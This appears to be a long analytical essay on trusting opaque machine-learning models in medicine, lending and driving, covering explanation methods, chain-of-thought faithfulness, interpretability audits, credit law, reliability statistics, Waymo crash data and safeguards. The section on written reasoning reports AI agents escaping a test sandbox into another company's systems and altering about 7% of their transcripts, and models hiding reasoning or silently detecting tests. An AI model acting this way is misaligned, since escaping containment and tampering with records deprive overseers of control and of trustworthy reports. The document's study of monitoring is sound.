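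Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. Guided BackProp highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit even though the network had learned nothing true about digits.

*Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites a 2021 finding by Yona and Greenfeld that this test's results depend on the data used, so the test alone isn't enough to rank methods. Passing it is also weak evidence, since it shows only that the heatmap depends on the model's weights, not that it correctly describes their effect. Failing it is still a good reason not to use a method to debug a medical model.

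### Methods that disagree

Using several explanation methods may not make up for the faults of one, because the methods can disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

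They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was worse for text, where most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. For images, agreement depended on the pair. LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one case, agreed closely with a version of SHAP on which patches of an image mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, however, had a correlation of 0.001 across pixels.

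Krishna and colleagues also asked users which explanation they would rely on when two disagreed. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Some disagreement is harmless because the methods answer different questions, but a developer with six explanations to choose from can pick the one that makes the model look best.

A recent proof suggests that better software won't remove the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. (A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, which is different from the completeness of Shapley values.) If two blood tests rise and fall together, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first test, and the next run a model that relies more on the second,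 so a faithful ranking has to change between runs. A stable ranking misdescribes one of the models unless it ranks the tests as tied, which makes it incomplete. The proof assistant Lean, which checks mathematics step by step, has verified the theorem.

A tie between factors may be the accurate answer, and a developer can use it. It is less useful to a lender that retrains its model every month and has to tell each applicant which factor counted most.

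### Could a doctor spot a biased model?

An explanation with all these faults might still protect patients if it helped a doctor notice that something was wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

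Clinicians first diagnosed two cases without any AI and got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. For the next six cases they saw a model's predictions, and roughly half of them also saw heatmaps. In three of the six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith describe one such model in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. It gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and the heatmap might highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

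| Model shown | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the lost points, which is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is possible, but even 7.2 points would not have made up for the loss. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the heatmaps obvious, showing the model relying entirely on areas unrelated to the illness, and had expected clinicians to notice. The experiment was an online survey of relatively young clinicians. People might be more careful with real patients, but they would also have less time.

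The heatmaps did contain the evidence. A developer who looked at 200 of them together for elderly patients would probably have noticed that bones were repeatedly highlighted and asked why, but a clinician sees one patient at a time and has a diagnosis to make. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against treating explanations as a safeguard in clinical use, but much weaker evidence against using them during development.

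Other studies have found that explanations help when the model is mostly right, or at least do no harm. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment in which radiologists given heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those given only the model's output. It also argues that people rely on human experts even though the reasons experts give often don't match how they reached their judgements. That is fair, but a doctor's training and record give patients other grounds for trust, and a new model has no such record.

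The benefit is also inconsistent. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% once they also saw heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. A hospital could reasonably give its doctors heatmaps, but it should not accept a model on the assumption that heatmaps will expose a flaw.

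### Reasons written by a language model

A large language model can generate an explanation of its output in plain English. Many recent models generate a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. If this text faithfully described how the model reached its answer, it would be far more useful than a heatmap.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers usually ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint must have influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Early results were poor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, mentioned such hints only 25% of the time.

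*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the hidden reasoning passages acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so a doctor who reads only the answer would miss most of these acknowledgments. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

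Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the test is unfair. A short text can't mention everything that influenced a huge calculation, so an omission may mean that the account is incomplete rather than false. When they replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, which suggests that the reasoning had mattered even though it left out the hint. When they sampled 16 answers to each question, one small model mentioned the professor at least once for nearly 90% of questions. But extra attempts made little difference when the hints were hidden in the formatting or in data tags.

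The distinction matters less to the person affected than to a researcher. Suppose a model recommends sending a patient home mainly because the referral note said "probably fine", but its reasoning mentions only oxygen levels. Every sentence in that reasoning may be true and may even have contributed to the recommendation. The patient still hasn't been told the main reason, and the doctor won't have 16 versions to compare.

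Written reasoning is more useful for catching misbehaviour, because even an incomplete account can reveal it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring this reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warn that the opportunity may be fragile. An incident in July 2026 illustrates both points. AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke out of their restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its monitor for written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. But outside investigators evaluated transcripts and found that the agents had made small alterations to roughly 7% of them.

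Newer models seem to be getting harder to monitor this way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tested the most advanced models before release and found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A hospital that accepts a language model because its reasoning looks sound should therefore repeat the hint test on every new version.

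### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also try to read a model's calculation directly instead of asking the model for its reasons. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the optimistic case for this in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He hoped for something like a brain scan that would probably reveal a wide range of faults, including ones nobody had looked for, and said that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He described an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. If he is right, opacity through mismatch is temporary, and a project that rejects a model because of it should plan to reconsider the decision.

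Google DeepMind's interpretability team was more sceptical. Henry quotes its December 2025 statement that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over many steps in complicated settings. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts, but has since shifted more effort to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months. The team has retreated from its original ambition, though one reason is that partial methods have become useful.

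One of those methods translates a network's internal state into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe in text the list of numbers inside the model at one moment, and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the internal state.

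Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found, without having planned to, cases where the model apparently took itself to be in a test but did not write this down. This matters for safety because a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it. On a benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, AI auditors with the method did better than those without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. But the method's training does not directly reward true descriptions, and two copies of a model could in principle pass information through misleading text, so the researchers confirmed their main findings with other methods.

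Simpler tools also work to some extent. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons before and after extra training, which helped an auditor find behaviours the training had introduced. Most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge appeared to hide that knowledge instead of removing it. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

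As of late 2026, these methods can find some flaws that nobody had specified in advance, which attributions and heatmaps rarely do, but they can't show that no others remain. A developer can measure how often auditors catch planted flaws, but natural flaws may be harder to find. The methods also require access to a model's internal numbers, which a hospital doesn't have if it uses the model through a company's servers. Such a hospital has reason to ask the developer for an audit report. A clean report should count in the model's favour, but it isn't enough on its own to justify using the model.

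### When a lender must give reasons

Amodei also mentioned that opaque models face a legal barrier in mortgage lending, because the law requires explanations. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, give people who are refused credit a right to the specific, principal reasons. The lender cannot just reply that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or failed its internal standards. The official commentary on the rule adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. It doesn't require the lender to explain why a factor counted against the applicant, so a true reason can be lawful even if the applicant can't see why it mattered.

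For scoring systems, the commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and naming the factors with the largest shortfalls. A clerk could do this exactly for a points score or an additive model that has no terms for pairs of features. With an opaque model, the lender has to estimate how much each factor contributed to the score, usually by attribution, and the choice of comparison can change which factor ranks first, as it did for the pneumonia patient.

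On 26 May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022), the federal regulator, confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* explains that this applied even to models so complex that the lender itself could not accurately identify the reasons. In a footnote to the circular, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The following year the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not tick reasons on its sample forms if those reasons did not accurately describe the decision.

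The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* notes that the bureau withdrew several items on AI and credit refusals at the same time and might reissue some of them. But the circular had interpreted an existing duty, so withdrawing it did not repeal the Act or Regulation B. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) suggests that lenders document how their policies follow the law, and warns that federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits will continue.

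The American duty therefore rules out a model for credit decisions if the lender cannot reliably find the true principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can test this on a sample of past refusals by changing each stated factor to a value typical of successful applicants and checking whether the model's score improves. It should also change factors in combination, since two problems may each be enough to cause a refusal. If the stated reasons often make no difference, the lender needs a better explanation method or a different model, however accurate the current one is.

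### What European law asks for

The European Court of Justice considered a similar question in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the check had worked. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to such decisions can demand meaningful information about the logic involved.

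The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form that the person can understand. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

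This standard is in one way easier for opaque models to meet than the American one, because the lender doesn't have to divide a refusal among the factors. The lender can rerun the model with a higher income and report exactly what happens, even for a neural network. That answers a definite question, which is what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. But a supplier that refuses to reveal anything would struggle to meet the Court's requirement. A lender should reject a model if the supplier won't let it run such comparisons or won't disclose the method even to a regulator. It should also reject a model whose output varies so erratically that no one can explain it honestly and intelligibly.

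The right in that case applies to decisions made solely by automated means. Since a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, these include a score that a lender relies on heavily. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

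Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main obligations for these high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, which is in a different chapter from those obligations but depends on the same definition of high-risk. A lender or hospital would be wise to assume that people can already use the right.

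Article 86 concerns the decision, not the model's calculation, so a hospital can comply with it while using an opaque model as an adviser. A doctor who sends a patient home can explain that the model rated the risk as low, and that she based the decision on the patient's normal oxygen level and X-ray. But the explanation has to be true. If the doctor followed the score and looked for reasons afterwards, the score was the main element of the decision, and the hospital would have to account for that. If a network alone decides who gets a bed and nobody can identify the main grounds for a particular refusal, Article 86 gives the hospital a reason to reject that use of the model, even if the same network could lawfully be used as an adviser.

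## Can testing show that the system is safe enough?

A hospital that can't understand how a model works, and doesn't trust the explanations that come with it, can still count the model's mistakes. Once the hospital has decided how rare serious mistakes must be, based on how often its doctors make them, it needs to know whether it could collect enough evidence to show that the model stays within that limit. A year of testing might be enough for some limits, but others are so strict that nobody could ever do enough testing.

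### The rule of three

Suppose a model makes a serious error in a share p of cases, and the cases don't affect one another. It gets through one case safely with probability 1 − p, so it gets through n cases in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 100, the model has a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without a serious error, so a clean record of that length proves little. Its chance of getting through 300 cases is only 4.9%. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, which means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

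p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, the model would pass all n trials less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the model is safe. The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two.

Suppose the hospital's limit is that no more than 1 in 1,000 of the patients the model sends home die as a result. To show that the model meets this limit, the hospital would have to follow 3,000 such patients with no such death, or about 4,700 with one. A group of large hospitals could do that in a year or so.

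Some safety-critical equipment on civil aircraft is allowed at most one failure per billion hours. Showing by testing that equipment meets this limit takes about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one unit running day and night. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 34 years.

### Limits that apply to all software

Engineers worked this out long before machine learning was common in such systems. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considered a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, even a test of 10,000 copies of the system at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

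They also looked at shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the limit after 23 repairs. But after each repair the remaining bugs cause failures less often, so the last of the 23 would take more than 300,000 years to appear.

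Another shortcut is to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. This works only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than if their failures had been independent. Neural networks trained on the same pictures may well fail on the same inputs too.

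Systems that receive inputs slowly are an exception. If a system receives one input a day in use, but a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same limit takes about 16 months. A pneumonia model also receives inputs slowly, but fast computation wouldn't help the hospital much, because it would still have to wait for enough real patients whose outcomes it knows.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on similar arguments they had made two decades earlier. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but testers then had to ask whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program checking the results was correct. They said they had not proposed a universal numerical limit on what testing can show, since that depends on the system and the evidence available. If nobody can demonstrate the required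 reliability, they wrote, the choice is to deploy with limited confidence or not to deploy. Society can also accept a looser limit, at least early in a system's life, and something like this happened with driverless cars. Littlewood and Strigini thought that accepting a looser limit should be an open political decision about acceptable risk.

### What learning adds

Engineers can gain confidence that conventional software contains no faults by building it carefully and checking it against a specification, but learned models mostly lack this advantage. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers how regulators can certify a new aircraft after perhaps 1,000 test flights, when the Airbus A320 series has made more than 62 million. A thousand flights without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, so regulators also rely on confidence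 that the software is fault-free. At first, this confidence has to cover only a small fleet for about six months. If nothing goes wrong, that record supports the next six months with a larger fleet, and the process repeats.

A pedestrian detector has no complete specification to check it against. It also gets some pictures wrong in ordinary tests, so no one could believe it is free of faults. Its developers can still release it in stages, but they have to rely much more on counting failures.

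Rare situations make the counting harder. Suppose a car fails whenever it meets a certain situation, which arises once in 10 million miles on average. A million test miles have about a 90% chance of missing it. If there are a thousand different situations like this, the car will meet one every 10,000 miles on average. After the developers find and fix a hundred of them, it will still meet one about every 11,000 miles.

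Some failures are discovered very late. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, recalled its cars in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. By then, its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver.

The bound of 3/n also applies only to cases like those in the test. The pneumonia model from the Mayo Clinic badly underestimated the risk for the sickest patients in Boston, and more testing at the Mayo Clinic would not have revealed this.

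Retraining is a further problem because it changes the weights and so produces a new model. A strict tester would restart the count of failure-free cases after each retraining. An engineer can sometimes show that a change to hand-written code affects only one function, but a change to a network's training data can alter its behaviour on any input.

Researchers are studying how much old evidence a team can keep after a system or its operating conditions change. In a worked example, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving car that moves to somewhat easier conditions, where 9% of scenarios are adverse instead of 14%. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, confidence in the car is 84%. A further 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raise this only to about 90%, and more make little difference. *The Impact of Operational-Data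 Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar method for software updates, but it depends on assumptions that the update is an improvement, which is in doubt for a retrained network.

Testing also relies on a model behaving the same way in use as it does under test, but recent language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

### How many miles would be enough?

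In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If C is the desired confidence and R is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure, the number of failure-free miles needed is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With confidence (C) at 95% and reliability (R) at 99.9999989%, the required test distance (n) is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet, the best known at the time, had driven about 1.3 million miles.

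That is the smallest useful figure, because it assumes no deaths. The table gives the distances for more demanding claims and for less serious events, all at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
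| 20% better than human drivers (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars. They recommended simulation and other methods, along with pilot studies as a step towards wider use. They also warned that some uncertainty would remain whatever developers did.

### What Waymo's mileage settles

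Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. In June 2026, it reported that over more than 220 million driverless miles up to the end of March, its cars had been in 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have been in the same areas (Waymo, 2026). With three more months of data, its safety page now covers 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas and shows 95% fewer such crashes.

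Waymo takes its crash data from reports that it must file with the federal government, and uses police records to identify serious injuries. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault or whether the injured person was inside or outside its car. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and estimated mileage from the same counties. The benchmark excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

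The benchmark rate is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or about 58 over the whole distance. Waymo reports 55 fewer, so its cars were in about three. Chance could have kept the count low, but the 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 crashes would be 85% below the benchmark. The cars would still have the lower crash rate if the benchmark were six times the true rate. The mileage is therefore enough to settle the claim about serious injuries, at least for these cities and kinds of road.

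It doesn't settle the claim about deaths. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the upper bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is no better than the national rate. With one death, the bound would be about 1.7. (The national rate includes freeways and motorcycles, so it is only a rough yardstick for taxis on city streets.)

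How much longer this will take depends on what share of deaths the cars prevent. If they prevent 80%, a total of about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of proving that they are better than human drivers. At its pace of just over 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total around the end of 2027. If the cars prevent only 20%, Waymo would need the 11 billion miles in the table, which would take more than 50 years at that pace.

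Deaths that a Waymo car did little to cause can also delay the answer. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports such a case in Dallas, which is outside the five areas in the analysis. Counting deaths regardless of fault means the count doesn't depend on the company's judgement about who was to blame, but each additional death of this kind adds roughly 140 million miles to the distance needed, or about eight months of driving.

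Another gap in the record is that Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, partly because smaller groups would give weaker results. Just to show that it was no worse than human drivers, a new release would have to cover about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash, which would take the whole fleet about three and a half weeks. The 271 million miles are evidence about past versions, and evidence that Waymo has managed its updates well so far. For each new version, Waymo relies on acceptance tests and a safety case.

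### How far to trust the figures

Quartz notes that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, and that critics want more independent studies. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026) describes one such study, the institute's analysis of federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate reports, then judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

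The results for all police-reportable crashes varied more by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. The study isn't fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage data. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. A city considering a different operator can't assume that Waymo's results apply to that operator.

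Part of the 82% figure comes from Waymo raising the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the roughly 32% of their injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars would still be in about 74% fewer injury crashes. The company makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, where a more likely source of error is missing police reports. If Waymo doesn't obtain a report in time, it records the severity as unknown. If seven more crashes turned out to be serious, the total would be ten, still 83% below the benchmark.

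Critics could also object that the benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and old cars. It is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when a robotaxi replaces an average car journey, but not for judging whether the robotaxi drives better than a sober, attentive person. The age of the cars seems to matter little. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re. It found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

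The remaining criticisms concern what the data leave out. Quartz mentions that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The five areas have little snow, and the analysis excludes freeways. Waymo's figures also wouldn't include harms other than crashes, such as a patient's death caused by a late ambulance. An article on thevergetoday.pages.dev describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and points out that such incidents rarely show up in the federal data.

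None of this comes close to overturning the finding on serious injuries, but it does limit where a team can apply that finding. A company that wanted to run the same cars on snowy country roads would have to collect new evidence, though some of the existing evidence might still apply.

### What this means for the Berlin group

One of the Berlin researchers whom Both observed objected to a learned pedestrian detector because "you don't know what it learns". Waymo's cars rely heavily on neural networks that nobody can interpret either. The evidence that the cars are safe came from driving a few of them at first and then many more.

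So the researcher was right about the opacity, but opacity did not rule out good evidence of safety. The objection has not held up as a reason for the whole field to avoid machine learning, though the group's own decision is easier to defend. Driving one car day and night at 25 miles an hour, the group would have covered about 219,000 miles a year and needed some 65 years to show that serious injuries were no more common than with human drivers. Five to eight people with one car could not get the evidence that later vindicated the method, but they could trace what their hand-written rules would do.

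Waymo's record also reflects the whole service, not the neural networks alone. The cars have several kinds of sensor, can ask a human agent for advice in confusing situations, and stay within areas that the company has chosen. The mileage doesn't show that the networks would be safe without these supports, so a developer who copied only the networks could not use it as evidence that their own system was safe.

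### Exposing people before the evidence exists

Gathering evidence from operation exposes passengers and other road users to the cars before anyone knows how safe they are. According to IIHS, Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited operation in Austin in 2024. In February 2023, Waymo (2023) reported two police-reportable collisions in its first million driverless miles. At the rates in the later IIHS study, human drivers would have had about four. But cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time, so the crash record could not yet show that robotaxis were safer than ordinary cars, even though people in Phoenix and San Francisco were already riding in them.

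Releasing the cars in stages limits the harm an unsafe system can do before anyone notices. If a robotaxi fleet were twice as dangerous as human drivers, it would have about 38 injury crashes over five million miles, compared with about 19 for human drivers on Waymo's benchmark. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, so the company would detect the problem after about 19 extra injury crashes, one of them serious. If it had instead gone straight to 271 million miles, there would have been about 1,000 extra injury crashes, 57 of them serious.

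The small fleet can reveal the problem because the test measures minor events, which are common, rather than deaths. This assumes that a system with few minor crashes will also have few severe ones, which is plausible for cars but not guaranteed. A model could handle everyday traffic well and still fail in a rare situation where the failure kills people.

Companies can further reduce the risk of testing with supervised trials, in which a trained operator sits behind the wheel and takes over when something looks wrong. Engineers then work out what the car would have done otherwise. This is partly guesswork, and a person who watches a car drive well for hours tends to stop paying attention.

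Simulation can test a system without putting anyone at risk. Waymo reports that it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This was useful evidence when the company had few driverless miles. But human drivers caused all of these crashes, so rerunning them can't reveal a new kind of crash that only a learned system would cause, such as one from driving past a closed ramp into a construction site.

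A hospital can do something similar by running a model silently at first, as Duke did with Sepsis Watch. This works well when the model predicts an event the hospital will observe anyway, but less well for a pneumonia model used to decide who goes home. If the model's output favors discharge but doctors admit the patient and she recovers in hospital, nobody learns whether she would have recovered at home. At some point the hospital has to let the model influence real discharges, perhaps starting with patients whom a doctor also considers low-risk and phoning each of them the next day.

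Staged release does not help when a single early failure would be a disaster. Littlewood and Strigini mention the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor, which was allowed at most one failure in a billion demands. Nobody would install an unproven learned model there to learn from its first few failures. Lack of evidence is sufficient reason to reject a model for a system like that, unless safeguards can greatly reduce what the model has to get right.

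## Can safeguards that are not learned contain the model's errors?

A model has less to get right if a separate safeguard keeps people safe. Suppose a neural network controls a robot arm that sorts parcels, and nobody can prove that it will never swing the arm at a worker. The factory puts the robot behind a light curtain, a row of beams that cuts the motor's power when anyone breaks one. The workers' safety then no longer depends on the network being right about them. Engineers still have to show that the curtain works, but they can take it apart and list the ways it can fail.

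A safeguard that is not learned can contain the model's errors if it can detect danger without solving the problem the model was meant to solve, and if a safe action is available when it does.

### How much the safeguards have to make up

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the U.S. National Academies, concludes that machine learning methods cannot meet the error rates required of safety-critical systems by themselves, so engineers have to design systems that are safer than their learned parts. The best image classifier it cites mislabels 3% of pictures on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, whereas a common requirement for a safety-critical system is an error rate of one in a billion.

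The comparison is rough because many ImageNet mistakes would not matter to a car, a car sees the same pedestrian in many successive frames, and engineers usually count failures per hour instead of per picture. But even if only one mistake in 1,000 were dangerous, the classifier would still make dangerous mistakes about 30,000 times too often.

The committee attributes much of the problem to a difference in working habits. Machine learning researchers mostly measure a model by itself, using an average score that rare events hardly affect. Safety engineers start from a written specification and work out how each part can fail and what happens next. A learned component has no such specification and is vulnerable to distribution shift. The National Academies describe a learned controller that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second, but lost easily to human champions after a small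 change to the course.

### Backups, limits and votes

In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC issued a technical report on AI in safety systems, ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), recommends designing the system to tolerate failures rather than merely improving the model, and describes three such designs.

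One such safeguard is a conventional backup that takes over when a monitor detects trouble. The backup can be a simpler controller that does the job less well, or a switch that cuts the power. Engineers must know in advance how the monitor can recognise trouble and what action would be safe whenever it might trigger.

Finding a reliable sign that the model is wrong is often the hard part. A monitor can check whether the input resembles the training data, but simple limits on the input are unlikely to reveal gaps in that data. For example, every pixel of an image can have a normal brightness while the image shows something the network has never seen. The monitor can instead use the network's own confidence, but TR 5469 warns that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. The backup also fails if the monitor triggers it too late to reach a safe state.

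Another design is a supervisor that restricts the model's outputs to a safe set. A hospital could let a network adjust the rate of a drug infusion while a short fixed program caps it at the highest safe rate for the patient's weight. Engineers must know where the boundary of the safe set lies. The network can still give a patient the wrong dose if the cap is loose, but if the cap is very tight, the fixed program effectively sets the dose and the hospital gains nothing from the network.

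Boundaries are harder to set for things that move. A car that travels at speed v and can slow down at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is 33 metres. A supervisor that forbids the network to drive within 10 metres of an obstacle would hit the brakes at 10 metres and still strike the obstacle at almost 17 metres per second. The supervisor has to limit the speed earlier, so that at every distance d

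v² ≤ 2ad

Control engineers use a method called barrier functions to find such rules, which keep a system in states from which it can always stay safe. The guarantee holds only if the measured distance is right, the brakes perform as expected and the obstacle stays where it is. According to the National Academies, most robotics problems are so complex that such methods have limited use.

The remaining design has several models vote. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presents it as the option for cases where engineers know of neither a backup nor safe limits. For the vote to help, the models must fail on different inputs, as separately written programs must. If three models are each wrong on 1% of inputs, independently, the majority is wrong on about 3 inputs in 10,000. If half of each model's errors come from inputs that fool all three, the majority is wrong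 on about 5 in 1,000, which is only a halving of a single model's error rate.

TR 5469 suggests making the models differ in their developers, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. This should help, but voting is still the weakest of the three designs for a team that distrusts learning, because only the vote counter is conventional and safety depends on the networks.

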